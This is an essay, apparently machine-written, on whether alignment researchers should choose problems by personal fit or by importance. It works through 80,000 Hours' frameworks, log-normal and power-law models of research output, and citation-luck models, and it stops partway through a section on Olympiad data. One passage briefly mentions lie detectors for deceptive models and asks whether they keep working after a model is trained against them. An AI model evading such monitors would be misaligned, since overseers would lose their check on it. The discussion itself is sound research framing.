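# Personal Fit Versus Problem Importance in Choosing Alignment Research

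## What fit and importance mean in choosing an alignment problem

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. It covers many problems, and anyone who joins the field has to pick one to work on. The choice depends on how much good would come from progress on the problem and on how well the person would do the work. Several career guides for the field tell newcomers to base the choice on the quality of their own work.

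A hypothetical researcher with a doctorate in machine learning programs very well, has published two experimental papers and has not proved a theorem since her first degree. She has two job offers. One is to prove theorems about debate, a method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check directly, and the other is to build lie detectors that read a language model's internal state. She believes the debate problem matters about twice as much, but she expects to be a good deal better at lie detection. Whether she should take the lie-detection job depends on how many times better she would be, and on whom or what she is comparing.

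### Four kinds of alignment problem

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review written for governments, describes alignment as an open scientific problem with several promising directions. In *Our priority research areas*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that funds alignment research, sorts the open questions by academic discipline, roughly from most theoretical to most empirical. Four examples show how much the work varies.

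Scalable oversight is the problem of rewarding an AI system for the right behaviour when people can no longer judge that behaviour efficiently. In debate, two AI agents argue and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. According to UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, every debate protocol so far is insufficient in some way. Many of the open questions, such as whether a known bound is tight or whether a theorem still holds under a weaker assumption, call for proofs. This side of the problem needs people with a strong background in mathematics or theoretical computer science.

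Mechanistic interpretability aims to understand the computational mechanisms inside neural networks (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). Lie detection is part of this field. In the simplest version, researchers train a small classifier on a model's internal activations to tell honest answers from deceptive ones. UK AISI's *Interpretability* lists open questions about these detectors, including whether they still work after a developer has trained a model against them, and whether several detectors together work better than one. Answering these questions takes a lot of programming and many experiments.

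UK AISI's *Learning Theory* is about how training shapes a model's behaviour in new settings. A model can do well on its training objective and still act unsafely when the inputs change. Statisticians and machine learning theorists have the most relevant background for this problem.

UK AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* describes evaluation as turning imprecise questions about alignment into tasks that researchers can measure. This work requires careful experimental design and solid software.

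Rough tests of aptitude for these kinds of work differ quite a bit. Charlie Rogers-Smith (2022), in *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, suggests that theoretical work may suit someone who could have got into a top doctoral programme in mathematics or computer science theory. For engineers on empirical projects, he quotes a hiring test from the AI company DeepMind, which is whether the applicant can reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. Some people, probably including the researcher with two offers, would pass one of these tests and fail the other.

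### Importance

The importance of a problem is how much good a typical competent researcher would do by working on it for a year, given how many people already work on it. Some writers, such as Effective Altruism Concepts in *Importance, neglectedness, tractability*, use the word to mean only the size of the problem, which doesn't depend on how many people work on it.

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, breaks the broader quantity into three factors in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*:

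- scale: how much better the world would be if somebody solved the problem;
- solvability: what fraction of the problem a doubling of the present effort would solve;
- neglectedness: how few people and how little money the problem has now.

The factors multiply. Suppose 100 people work on a problem and doubling their number would solve a tenth of it. One newcomer adds 1% to the effort and so solves about 0.1% of the problem. If 1,000 people were already working on it and doubling their number would still solve a tenth, the newcomer would solve about 0.01%. Multiplying the fraction solved by the problem's scale gives the good the newcomer does.

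Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, created the original framework, and 80,000 Hours developed it further. 80,000 Hours uses the framework to compare areas as different as global health and factory farming, and in *How to choose which world problem to focus on* also recommends it for comparing projects within one area. A researcher can therefore use it to compare two alignment problems, though she will have to supply most of the numbers herself. UK AISI does not rank the areas it describes, and it warns readers not to take the amount of detail on an area as a sign of its importance.

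### Personal fit

Personal fit is how productive a person would be in a line of work compared with the others likely to do it. 80,000 Hours' *Personal fit* makes this a ratio: the person's long-run productivity in the job, divided by the average productivity of the other people likely to take it. A fit of 1 means average output and a fit of 2 means twice the average. Fit then enters a simple formula:

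total impact = (average impact of the option) × (personal fit)

80,000 Hours gives the example of someone who expects to be average in option A and in the top 30% in option B. If the top 30% produce twice as much as the average, B could be the better choice even if A is up to twice as valuable for an average person.

80,000 Hours' scoring framework defines fit slightly differently, on a scale from 0 to 4 points where every two points represent a factor of ten. Someone with no motivation or relevant skills therefore differs from a potential world leader in the field by a factor of 100. Few people choosing between two research problems face a gap that large, because they have usually already ruled out the problems that suit them very poorly.

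The ratio compares a person with other people, but someone choosing a problem is comparing their own options, and the two comparisons can give different answers.

Suppose that the researcher would be three times as productive as the average person on lie detection, and that lie detection has an importance of 1 and debate an importance of 2. If she would be half as productive as average on debate, the formula gives 3 for lie detection and 1 for debate, so she should build lie detectors. If she learns fast and works hard, and would be twice as productive as average on debate, lie detection still scores 3 but debate scores 4, so she should choose debate. Her fit for lie detection is the same in both cases, so although it is a good reason for an employer to hire her, it does not by itself determine which offer she should accept.

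In general, the better-suited problem wins when

(fit for the better-suited problem) ÷ (fit for the more important problem) > (importance of the more important problem) ÷ (importance of the better-suited problem)

For her, the right-hand side is 2. The general ability effect, which changes her productivity equally on every problem, cancels out of the left-hand side. This leaves only the match effect, the part of her productivity that is specific to one problem. Figures on how much researchers differ from each other include both effects, so they don't directly give the left-hand side.

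The baseline for fit changes with the problem, because the "other people likely to take the job" are different for each one. If debate attracts mainly gifted mathematicians, her ratio there will look poor partly because she is being compared with them. This is fine as long as the average impact in the formula is also that of those mathematicians. If she instead uses the average impact of a typical competent researcher, she must measure her fit against that researcher too, or she will underrate herself.

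All of this assumes she is choosing alone. EA Forum's *Personal fit* points out that the ratio measures absolute advantage, and that comparative advantage matters once people can coordinate. A group dividing several problems among its members may gain most if one of them works on a problem that isn't her best fit.

### Putting numbers on unequal output

The case for fit starts from the observation that some researchers produce far more than others. A distribution is heavy-tailed when a few cases hold a large share of the total. One convenient measure of this is the share held by the top 1%, which would be 1% if everyone produced the same amount.

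One common model of such inequality is the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of a quantity follows a bell curve. It arises when many factors multiply. Someone 20% better than a typical colleague at each of five of these factors, such as choosing questions and writing code, produces about 2.5 times as much (1.2 to the fifth power), while someone 20% worse at each produces about a third as much.

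A single number, the spread, describes how unequal a log-normal distribution is. The spread, written σ, is the standard deviation of the logarithm. A person who stands z standard deviations above the middle of the bell curve produces

output = median × e^(σz)

where e is about 2.718. One standard deviation up therefore means e^σ times the median. The 99th percentile lies about 2.33 standard deviations up. With σ = 0.87, the exponent is 0.87 × 2.33, or a little over 2, and the person at the 99th percentile produces about 7.5 times the median.

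The top 1%'s share of the total is the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies below σ − 2.33. For σ = 0.87, that point is −1.46, and about 7% of the curve lies below it, so the top 1% produce about 7% of the total. A few large values also pull the average above the median; it equals the median times e^(σ²/2).

| Spread (σ) | One σ above the median | 99th percentile | Average | Share of the top 1% |
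|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 × median | 3.2 × median | 1.1 × median | 3% |
| 0.87 | 2.4 × median | 7.5 × median | 1.5 × median | 7% |
| 1.0 | 2.7 × median | 10 × median | 1.6 × median | 9% |
| 1.5 | 4.5 × median | 33 × median | 3.1 × median | 20% |

The gap between average and median affects the definition of fit. 80,000 Hours' *How to find the right career for you*, from its current career guide, compares a person with "the typical person in the field", while the older ratio uses the average. At σ = 0.87, the median researcher has a fit of 1 under the newer definition and about 0.7 under the older one. A researcher can use either definition as long as she uses it consistently.

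The same spread makes the top-30% example realistic, since at σ = 0.87 the top 30% produce about 2.1 times the average, close to the doubling that 80,000 Hours assumed. But the person in the example only *expects* to be in the top 30%, and may be wrong. Only differences in forecast output (what somebody could have predicted beforehand) can guide a choice, and these may not match differences in realised output (what people turned out to produce).

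The accuracy of a forecast here means its correlation with the outcome, written r, which runs from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect). In a table of hiring tests that 80,000 Hours reproduces, job performance correlates at 0.42 with structured interviews, 0.19 with unstructured interviews, and 0.07 with years of experience.

An inaccurate forecast needs shrinkage, which means pulling the estimate towards the average in proportion to its unreliability. Suppose a forecast places someone one standard deviation above the middle in a field where σ is 0.87. If the forecast were perfect, that person would produce 2.4 times the median output. If r is 0.42, the best guess is only 0.42 of a standard deviation above the middle, or about 1.4 times the median. The 0.42 figure comes from employment in general, and research may be easier or harder to predict.

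### The claim that fit swamps other differences

In *AGI safety career advice*, Richard Ngo (2023) advises people to choose among AGI safety jobs mainly by personal fit, which he defines as a combination of what a person is really good at and really enjoys. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He thinks "the difference between being a great versus a mediocre fit swamps other differences" in impact between most pairs of AGI safety jobs.

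He puts no number on this. His pairs also range widely, from research and engineering to operations and politics, and a person could easily be excellent at research and poor at politics. Two research problems require more of the same skills, so a person's fit for them is likely to differ less, though their importance may differ less too.

Rogers-Smith gives similar advice for a different reason. He concentrates on fit because he has no strong view on which alignment work is most valuable and sees widespread disagreement about it. Unlike Ngo's argument, his depends only on doubt about importance, not on large differences in fit. 80,000 Hours' answer depends on the range of options. In *AI safety technical research*, it holds that a person's impact in the various safety research roles probably depends mainly on fit, but its framework for global problems suggests that the choice of problem area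 may matter more than anything else in a career.

For the researcher with two offers, the claim holds only if her fit for lie detection is well over twice her fit for debate, after shrinkage. To find out, she needs estimates of:

- how unequal research output is, as a spread or a top-1% share;
- how much of that inequality comes from lasting differences in skill, and how much from luck and circumstance;
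- how far her own output would change from one problem to the other;
- how much her interest in the work would add to what she produces;
- how accurately she, or anyone advising her, can forecast these things before she starts;
- how much the two problems differ in importance, and how far to trust her guess that debate matters twice as much.

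## Measuring how unequal research output is

How unequal research output looks depends on which researchers one includes and whether one counts papers or citations. Among physicists with long careers, the top 1% account for about 7% of the citations and 4% of the papers. Among the more successful authors in the journal *Nature*, the top 1% account for about 26% of the citations. Using such a figure requires knowing which group it describes. For personal fit on an alignment problem, the relevant group is mostly trained researchers.

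### Early counts of papers

Alfred Lotka made the best-known early count of contributions per author in 1926. He used a sample of 6,891 authors listed in *Chemical Abstracts* between 1907 and 1916, and a smaller sample of physicists from a set of history tables. He found that the number of people who make n contributions is about 1/n² of the number who make one, and that about 60% of all contributors make only one (Coile, 1977, *Lotka's frequency distribution of scientific productivity*). Out of 1,000 authors, about 608 have one paper, 152 have two, 68 have three and 6 have ten. The exponent is often close to 2 but not exactly 2 (Black, 2000, *Lotka's law*).

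Lotka's rule is a power law: the number of authors falls as a fixed power of the number of papers they write. The share of papers written by the most productive authors depends on the maximum number of papers per author, which the rule does not set. If nobody writes more than 100 papers, the top 1% of authors write about 19% of the total. If the limit is 1,000 papers, they write about 38%. Both limits give almost the same numbers of authors with one, two or ten papers, so a good fit to ordinary authors is weak evidence about how much the most productive authors write.

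The physicist William Shockley sampled the staff of research laboratories, so his data included people who had published nothing. At Los Alamos, 161 staff published 258 papers in four years, and more than a third of the staff published none. In *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957), Shockley concluded that some people publish at least fifty times faster than others, a far bigger difference than in how fast people run a mile. He also found that a log-normal distribution described the number of papers per person among 88 research staff at Brookhaven National Laboratory.

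He explained this shape by supposing that producing a paper requires several abilities whose effects multiply. Stanford's *How to publish* lists eight: thinking of a good problem, working on it, recognising a worthwhile result, deciding when to stop and write up, writing adequately, profiting from criticism, submitting the paper, and persisting with improvements. Someone 50% better than a colleague at all eight would produce 1.5⁸, or about 26, times as much.

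How rare it is to produce 26 times the median depends on whether the eight abilities are correlated. Suppose that someone one standard deviation above the median at one ability is 50% better at it, which is a standard deviation of about 0.41 in natural logs. If the abilities are independent, the standard deviation of the log of their product is 0.41 × √8, or about 1.15. Someone one standard deviation up then produces about 3.1 times the median, and about one person in 430 produces at least 26 times the median. If people who are good at one ability tend to be good at the rest, the spread is larger and people this productive are more common.

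We cannot tell from paper counts which abilities matter in research or how many there are. In *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity*, Zener (1968) fitted the Los Alamos figures with three factors instead of eight. He assumed that each factor was equally likely to take any value between zero and a maximum. The average output is then one-eighth of the maximum, so 258 papers from 161 people imply a maximum of about 13 papers per person. The rest of the curve also matched the data closely. Zener was pleased with the number three because he had long told students that research takes curiosity, ability to learn and intellectual vigour.

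### The top share in different groups

According to a commonly quoted summary, the top 10% of researchers produce half of the work, the bottom half produce 15%, and the best produce about 100 times as much as the least productive. The first two figures correspond to a log-normal spread of between 1.0 and 1.3, at which the top 1% would produce 10% to 15% of the work. The third figure is of little use because the gap between best and worst grows with the sample size. For example, with a spread of 0.87, the 99th percentile is 57 times the 1st, and the 99.9th percentile is about 216 times the 0.1th.

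*How much does performance differ between people?* (Daniel and Todd, 2021), a self-described shallow literature review, has the most convenient collection of figures. Benjamin Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours. This table lists the entries most relevant to research, with two comparisons.

| Group | What counts as output | Share of the top 1% | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful *Nature* authors | citations, split between co-authors | 26% | 16 × median |
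| *Nature* authors with at least one full paper to their name | papers, split between co-authors | 14% | 9.5 × median |
| Physicists with long careers | citations | 7.2% | 7.5 × median |
| Exponential distribution, for comparison | (none) | 5.6% | 6.6 × median |
| Physicists with long careers | papers | 4.0% | 3.8 × median |
| Mathematicians with at least 133 publications | papers | 4.0% | 3.3 × median |
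| Applicants for jobs such as cook | output | 3.7% (probably 1.9%) | 1.7 × median |

The research figures come from curves fitted to the data, so they are smoother than the real records and less reliable at the extremes. For the physicists, the standard deviation of the natural log is 0.87 for citations and about 0.57 for papers. A physicist one standard deviation above the median on each measure therefore has 2.4 times the median number of citations but only 1.8 times the median number of papers.

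The published 3.7% for cooks appears to be a mistake. If the top 1% produce 3.7% of the output, they average 3.7 times as much as a typical applicant. But Daniel and Todd also put the 99.99th percentile for these jobs at only 2.2 times the median. They give a standard deviation of about 32% of the average. On a normal curve, the top 1% would then average about 1.85 times the overall average and produce about 1.9% of the total. Their other shares for these jobs are too high by the same factor of two. They warn that they had not checked their spreadsheets with maximum care.

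The correction changes one of their arguments. They compared 3.7% with 4.0% to show that a heavy-tailed distribution can be almost the same as a light-tailed one over the range that matters in practice. With the corrected figure, the share of papers written by the top 1% of physicists is about twice the share of output produced by the top 1% of cooks. The difference is still much smaller than you would expect from most talk of star scientists.

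### Who is in the group

The table includes only physicists who had published for at least twenty years, with at least ten papers in total and at least one every five years. Only 2,887 people in a very large set of physics papers met these conditions. The table therefore excludes everyone who left after a doctorate or published in bursts with long gaps.

Including those people makes output look far more unequal. *Publish or perish* (Fronczak, Fronczak and Hołyst, 2006) counted the papers of over 3 million authors in INSPEC, a database covering physics, electrical engineering and computing, from 1969 to 2004, and fitted a log-normal curve with a spread of 1.69. On that curve, the top 1% write between 21% and 26% of the papers, depending on how we treat the part of the curve below one paper. That is at least five times the physicists' 4.0%. Much of the difference reflects how long people stay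 in research rather than how productive they are while there.

Inequality in output also varies with career stage. Fronczak and colleagues followed scientists who began publishing in the same year and continued for at least 18 years. Early in their careers, the distribution of papers among them was close to exponential, and it developed a heavy tail only as they aged. An alignment researcher choosing a first or second problem will mostly work alongside early-career researchers, whose output so far is likely to be less unequal than that of senior physicists.

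The 26% for *Nature* is harder to interpret. It comes from data on 94,221 authors whose publishing careers in *Nature* appeared to be complete, which Petersen, Wang and Stanley (2009) analysed in *Methods for measuring the citations and productivity of scientists across time and discipline*. They fitted a power law only to authors with more than one "citation share" (a unit explained below), roughly the top tenth. The top 1% of that group is therefore about 94 people, or one in a thousand of the original authors.

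For a power law with exponent α, the share held by the top fraction p is

share = p^((α − 2)/(α − 1))

For *Nature*, α is 2.42, and p = 0.01 gives 26%. Small differences in α change this percentage a lot. Using the same method for all three journals, Petersen and colleagues estimated α at 2.65 for the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 2.25 for *Physical Review Letters*, which give about 16% and 40%.

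The 94,221 authors had an average of 0.46 citation shares each. If the power law describes the top tenth well, the top 1% of all authors held roughly 35% to 40% of all citation shares, which is more than the top 1% held within the selected group. Daniel and Todd suggest that more elite groups tend to be more unequal, though they say they don't know how generally this holds, and the *Nature* authors seem to be an exception.

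Both *Nature* figures also count only papers published in that journal, so someone with one paper there and eighty elsewhere counts as a one-paper author. They are therefore poor guides to how much research colleagues differ in output.

### How to share credit, and what to count

Petersen and colleagues calculate each author's citation share in two steps. They first divide a paper's citations by the average for papers in the same journal and year, so that older papers and heavily cited fields have no automatic advantage. They then split the result equally among the paper's authors. If a paper has four authors and twice the average number of citations, each author gets a share of 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5.

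Splitting credit equally among authors gives too much to the person who ran one analysis and too little to the person who had the idea. The usual alternative, full credit for every author, can hide a fall in the number of papers produced per researcher. Suppose ten researchers each write one paper alone, then work in pairs the next year and write one paper per pair. Each researcher still adds one paper to their list, but the group produces five papers instead of ten. *Productivity of a Scientist* found a similar pattern in data on over 53 million authors and nearly 90 million papers. Over the past century, the number of papers per scientist fell, while the typical scientist's own count stayed about the same.

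Average paper counts also differ between generations. Curves fitted by Fronczak and colleagues show that scientists who began in 1975 had published roughly 10 papers after 17 years, while those who began in 1985 had published about 17, so a raw count would make the younger group look 70% more productive. Computers may have contributed to the increase, as may the pressure to publish, which encourages people to spread one finding over several papers.

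Citations are spread more unequally across researchers than papers are, because a person's total citations depend on both how many papers they write and how many citations each paper gets. A citation count is probably closer to what a researcher cares about than a paper count, since it reflects at least some use by others. But it is a noisier measure of the person's productivity, because how often a paper is cited is partly luck.

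### The dispute over power laws

*The Best and the Rest* (O'Boyle and Aguinis, 2012) argued that job performance follows a power law rather than the normal curve that organisational psychologists had long assumed. Its largest study covered 490,185 researchers in 54 academic fields. For each field, O'Boyle and Aguinis identified everyone who had published in the five journals with the highest impact factors between January 2000 and June 2009, and counted each person's articles, giving every co-author full credit. A power law fitted the counts better than a normal curve in all 54 fields, and by a very large margin on average.

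This is good evidence against the normal curve, at least for this measure. It is much weaker evidence for a power law, because O'Boyle and Aguinis compared only those two curves. Many skewed curves would fit better than a normal curve when most people have one or two papers and nobody has fewer than one. Spain, Credé and colleagues (2017) argue in *Is individual job performance distributed according to a power law?* that the power-law conclusion does not follow, and they add the log-normal to the comparison.

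Other critics in the field objected to the measures. They argued that learning how performance is distributed requires data on the full range of performers, in comparable jobs, over a fixed period. Counting only articles in top journals leaves out everyone who published elsewhere or not at all, which removes most of the lower part of the distribution. When the critics used measures that came closer to these conditions, a normal curve fitted better. Daniel and Todd list two light-tailed examples, the average time call-centre staff take per call and the points basketball players score per minute on court. Nobody could raise either rate a hundredfold, so they may be a poor model for research, where one good idea can be worth far more than another.

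Herman Aguinis later revised the claim himself. Joo, Aguinis and Bradley (2017), in *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal*, compared seven distributions on 229 samples covering about 625,000 people. For 75% of the samples, the likeliest description was a curve with an exponential tail, which falls off faster than a power law. They connect each shape with a cause. In their account:

- a power law arises when a few people have sudden, unpredictable jumps in output;
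- a log-normal arises when past output makes later output easier;
- an exponential tail arises when some people simply add output at a faster steady rate.

If these links held, the shape would show whether past output predicts future output well. But several causes can produce similar curves, and Daniel and Todd give little weight to this group of papers because they doubt the statistical methods.

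### Why the top share is safer than the shape

A power law and a log-normal are hard to tell apart because they differ most at the high end, where there are few people to count. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, a power law is a straight line and a log-normal curves downwards, though only slightly when the spread is wide. For the INSPEC authors, the log-normal's slope is about −0.85 at one paper, −1.7 at ten and −2.5 at a hundred. Fronczak and colleagues found that two straight lines, with slopes of −1.67 and −2.87, also described the counts very well, even with over 3 million authors. Data errors add to the problem, because databases often merge people who share a surname and initials, which creates some false records of very productive authors.

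The top share avoids most of this, because one can calculate it from any set of positive numbers without first choosing a curve. Assuming the wrong curve can also make little difference to it. An exponential distribution gives the top 1% a share of 5.6%, between the physicists' shares of papers and of citations. Someone who wrongly assumed a log-normal with a spread of 0.75 would get about 5.8%. That difference hardly matters to a person deciding between two research problems.

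The top 0.01% hold 6.6% of the citation shares among successful *Nature* authors, but only 0.21% of the citations among physicists with long careers. This difference would matter to a funder hoping to find the best researcher in ten thousand. But estimates for so small a group depend almost entirely on which curve is fitted to the data, so few career decisions should rest on them.

### Computing and alignment researchers

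Direct figures on alignment researchers are scarce, so estimates have to rely on neighbouring fields. The closest recent data are on grants. In *On the nature of human performance in competitive endeavors*, Zhukov, Tsiamyrtzis and Pavlidis (2026) studied 1,323 American computer science faculty who had won awards from the National Science Foundation, a government funder. The median number of awards was 8, the middle half of the group had between 5 and 12, and the maximum was 79. These figures imply a spread of roughly 0.65 and that the top 1% won about 5% of the awards, both close to the values for physicists.

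Zhukov and colleagues tested three curves on roughly the top 80% of the group. The log-normal fitted well, a geometric curve (the whole-number version of an exponential) just passed, and the power law clearly failed. The sample leaves out faculty who won little or nothing, which probably makes the group look more equal than computer scientists in general. Grants are also a resource for doing research, so an award total is only indirect evidence of what someone discovered.

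People give much larger numbers for programmers, whose skills matter greatly for empirical alignment work. Daniel and Todd cite a press report in which a Google executive claimed a 300-fold difference in value, and a Netflix presentation that puts the best creative workers at ten times the average without giving a source. They also accept that some software engineers have ten times the output of others. These are opinions, some from employers with an interest in recruiting top performers.

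For alignment researchers who already have relevant training, a spread of 0.6 to 0.9 seems a reasonable starting range. Someone one standard deviation above the median would then produce 1.8 to 2.5 times as much as the median researcher. This range is a judgement based on analogy with physicists and computer scientists, and alignment research could be more unequal if a few people's choices of question matter far more than everybody else's results.

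### What papers and citations miss in alignment research

Alignment research is young for this kind of measurement. The figures for physicists are based on citations ten years after publication and cover only careers of at least twenty years. Few alignment researchers have worked on the subject that long. A citation count made today would mostly measure early attention.

A paper's citation count also depends on how many people could cite it. A paper on lie detectors may attract many citations because interpretability is popular and its tools are easy to reuse. A proof that a particular debate protocol fails may interest only a few dozen readers, even if it saves them years of work. Dividing a paper's citation count by the average for its journal and year, as Petersen and colleagues do, removes part of this difference, but only where each problem has its own journals. Without some correction,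 a researcher who compares her likely citations on the two problems will partly mistake audience size for fit.

Some useful work adds little to publication or citation counts. An engineer may write evaluation software that ten other teams rely on and appear as the seventh author of one paper. A team inside an AI company may find a flaw in a training method and fix it without publishing. Conversely, developers may cite a technique heavily because it makes models more useful to customers, even if it has little effect on whether the models behave as intended.

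Research can also do harm, for instance by giving developers false confidence in a detector that fails after further training. Paper and citation counts can't go below zero, so harmful work scores no lower than useless work. If one could measure contributions to alignment directly, and some were negative, they would reduce the total and raise the top 1%'s share, even if the best researchers had done nothing more. In an extreme case that share could exceed 100%. The top share is then no longer a sensible measure, but one can still compare what two people would each contribute.

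## Separating skill from luck and circumstance

A researcher choosing a problem needs to predict her future output, but the figures for physicists and computer scientists measure past output. Some of the inequality in those figures comes from lasting differences between people, and some from luck or the laboratory a person happened to join. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* compares this to a lottery, where winnings are very unequal even though every ticket had the same chance. If research worked like that, unequal past output would be no reason to choose a problem by fit.

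### A model of luck in citations

Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, tried to separate skill from luck using the 2,887 physicists with long careers whose top shares appear in the previous section. They first found that a physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any other paper they published.

This suggested that luck plays a large part, so they tested a model in which nothing else does. In that model, every paper by every physicist draws its citations from the same distribution, and physicists differ only in how many papers they write. The model failed because some people's papers did consistently better than other people's. Sinatra and colleagues therefore added a second factor:

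citations of a paper = Q × p

Citations are counted over a paper's first ten years. Q is specific to each scientist and stays the same for their whole career. The other factor, p, is luck, and each paper has its own value, drawn from a distribution that is the same for everyone. "Luck" here covers everything that varies between one person's papers, including how promising each project was. Being consistently good at picking promising projects raises a scientist's Q.

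For a scientist with many papers, Q is estimated as the geometric mean of the papers' citations divided by about 2.5, which is the exponential of 0.92, the average logarithm of p. A physicist with 20 papers that each have 10 citations has a Q of about 4. If one of those papers had 1,000 citations instead, her total citations would rise from 200 to 1,190, but her Q would rise only to about 5. A high Q therefore requires many well-cited papers. Three physicists in the sample who each wrote about 100 papers had Q values of 10.0, 3.3 and 1.5.

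Q also seems fairly stable. For 823 physicists with at least 50 papers, Sinatra and colleagues estimated Q separately from the first and second halves of the career. For 95% of them, the two estimates differed by no more than chance would produce. But with 25 papers in each half, chance alone can make the estimates differ by a factor of up to about 1.7, so the test could easily miss a moderate change in one person. Daniel and Todd also point to later research that found "hot streaks", short periods in which a scientist's papers do unusually well, which the model cannot represent.

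### Why luck matters less over a career

In the fitted model, luck varies much more than Q. The 99th percentile is 9.4 times the median for luck and 2.9 times the median for Q. A paper with 99th-percentile luck by a physicist with median Q will therefore get about three times as many citations as a paper with median luck by a physicist with 99th-percentile Q.

The variance of the logarithm (the square of the spread) is 0.93 for luck and 0.21 for Q. Because luck is independent of Q, the variances add to 1.14, and luck accounts for about 82% of the differences between single papers (0.93 ÷ 1.14).

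A physicist's luck varies independently from paper to paper, but their Q stays the same. If we average the logarithms over n papers, the variance due to luck falls to 0.93 ÷ n, while the variance due to Q stays at 0.21. After five papers, Q accounts for slightly more of the variance than luck does.

| Number of papers | Share of differences due to Q | Correlation of the record with Q |
|---|---|---|
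| 1 | 18% | 0.43 |
| 2 | 31% | 0.56 |
| 5 | 53% | 0.73 |
| 10 | 69% | 0.83 |
| 20 | 82% | 0.90 |

The researcher with two job offers has published two papers. If her field behaved like physics, their citations would correlate at about 0.56 with her Q, and she would have to wait ten years to count them. Twenty papers would be much more informative, but Daniel and Todd estimate that a citation record becomes a good measure of Q about 15 years into a career, which is long after most people have chosen their first few problems.

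Over a whole career, luck accounts for less than a tenth of the differences in total citations, because the median physicist in the sample wrote about 28 papers, which is enough for most of the luck to average out. The number of papers matters at least as much as Q, although Daniel and Todd conclude that career totals differ mainly because of Q. Total citations are roughly the number of papers times Q times average luck, so doubling the number of papers has the same effect as doubling Q. The fitted variance is 0.33 for the number of papers and only 0.21 for Q, and another 0.18 comes from the tendency of people with a high Q to write more papers. The number of papers may also depend more than Q does on how much help a person has.

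Sinatra and colleagues also tested whether Q, estimated from a physicist's first 20 papers, could predict their h-index after 40 papers. The h-index is the largest number h such that h of a scientist's papers have at least h citations each. The actual h-index fell within two standard deviations of the prediction for 71% of physicists. If the model's margins of error were right, the figure would have been about 95%, so those margins were too narrow. The forecast was also easier than it looks, because the first 20 of the 40 papers had already been used to estimate Q.

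Other creative fields show a similar pattern, though luck plays a smaller part. In *Success and luck in creative careers*, Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra (2019) fitted the same model to 28 kinds of career in film, music, books and science. They measured impact by counting ratings for films and books, plays for songs, and citations for papers. Christopher Nolan, who directed many popular films, has the highest Q of any film director, at about 1,719. Michael Curtiz, who directed *Casablanca* but no other film with nearly as much impact, has a Q of 4.8.

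Luck varied more than Q in every field. Luck's share of the differences between single works was lowest in classical music and hip-hop, at 51%, and was 56% in space science. It was 52% in theoretical computer science, the closest of these fields to debate theory. Based on that figure, we would learn as much about an author's Q from five papers in theoretical computer science as from roughly twenty papers by one of the physicists.

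The difference probably comes largely from who was sampled. The long-career physicists all published in one family of journals, and many people with a low Q would have left research too early to be included. Janosov and colleagues required only ten papers from each scientist and covered many more journals. Q varies more in a broader group, which makes luck's share smaller. Trained researchers choosing between alignment problems are also a selected group, though they have had much less time to drop out than the physicists.

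### Whether Q measures skill

Q describes a lasting difference in citations, and skill is only one possible cause of it. In Northeastern University's *New study*, Roberta Sinatra calls Q a measure of how the scientific community perceives a person's output. She adds that it may reflect where someone studied and worked, and even gender.

Simkin (2021), in *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, shows that differences like those in Q could arise even without any differences in skill. In his model, scientists copy references from one another's papers. He and a colleague had earlier estimated, from misprints repeated across reference lists, that about 80% of citations are copies. His simulation has 1,000 equally skilled scientists who each publish 25 papers, and the first round of citations is random. In each later round, scientists mostly copy earlier citations and are more likely to copy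 citations to authors who already have many, so a few authors get ahead by chance and stay ahead.

After 20 rounds, representing ten years, Simkin looked at the 25 most-cited papers. In more than half of his runs, at least one scientist had written three or more of them. With purely random citations, the chance of this is about 0.2%. The simulation also roughly reproduced the distributions of Q and p in the physics data. Simkin also found that Sinatra and colleagues had miscalculated their luck-only model's predictions. After he corrected the error, the model with Q still fitted better, but by much less.

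This is a good reason not to treat Q as pure skill, but it doesn't show that skill has no effect. The simulated scientists in Simkin's model publish all their papers at the start, so the model can't be used to test whether Q stays stable over a career. If reputation were the main cause, a scientist's later papers should generally be cited more than the early ones, because more people would know the author. The physicists' most-cited papers came at random points in the sequence, which is some evidence against reputation as the main cause.

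Prizes give a partly independent check on citation counts. Of the 22 winners of the Abel Prize, a leading award in mathematics, only 6 (27%) appear on a list of the 100,000 most-cited scientists, and Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, is not on it. But fewer than 1% of all mathematicians are on the list, and Simkin accepts that this difference could not have arisen if citations were completely random.

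Simkin is more sceptical about the link between Q and the Nobel Prize. In *Success in creative careers depends little on product quality* (Simkin, 2020), he estimates that the physics sample contains 25 Nobel laureates and that 5 of them are among the 25 physicists with the highest Q, a correlation of only 0.19 between a top-25 Q and a Nobel Prize. But correlations between two rare outcomes tend to look small. If Q were unrelated to winning the prize, we would expect only about 0.2 laureates in the top 25. Prize committees may also pay attention to fame.

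Simkin also uses the data on books and films to argue that a high Q is closer to an ability to market one's work. A book's number of ratings on Goodreads is almost unrelated to its average rating (a correlation of 0.02), and a film's number of ratings has a correlation of 0.15 with its average score from critics. This seems weaker evidence about research. Readers choose which books to read and rate, so an obscure book may get high ratings from the few people who were likely to enjoy it.

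Someone choosing a problem can reasonably treat Q as a mixture of skill, reputation and circumstances, in proportions that nobody has measured well. Q also includes any effect of the match between researcher and problem. If a physicist works on one kind of problem for thirty years, their Q reflects both their general ability and how well that kind of problem suits them, and the model cannot separate the two.

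### Evidence from before a career begins

A test taken at school avoids some of these difficulties because the people who take it have no scientific reputation yet. The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly competition for high-school students, with six problems worth seven points each. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) followed all 4,710 people who last competed between 1981 and 2000, and counted each person's mathematics papers and citations up to 2015.

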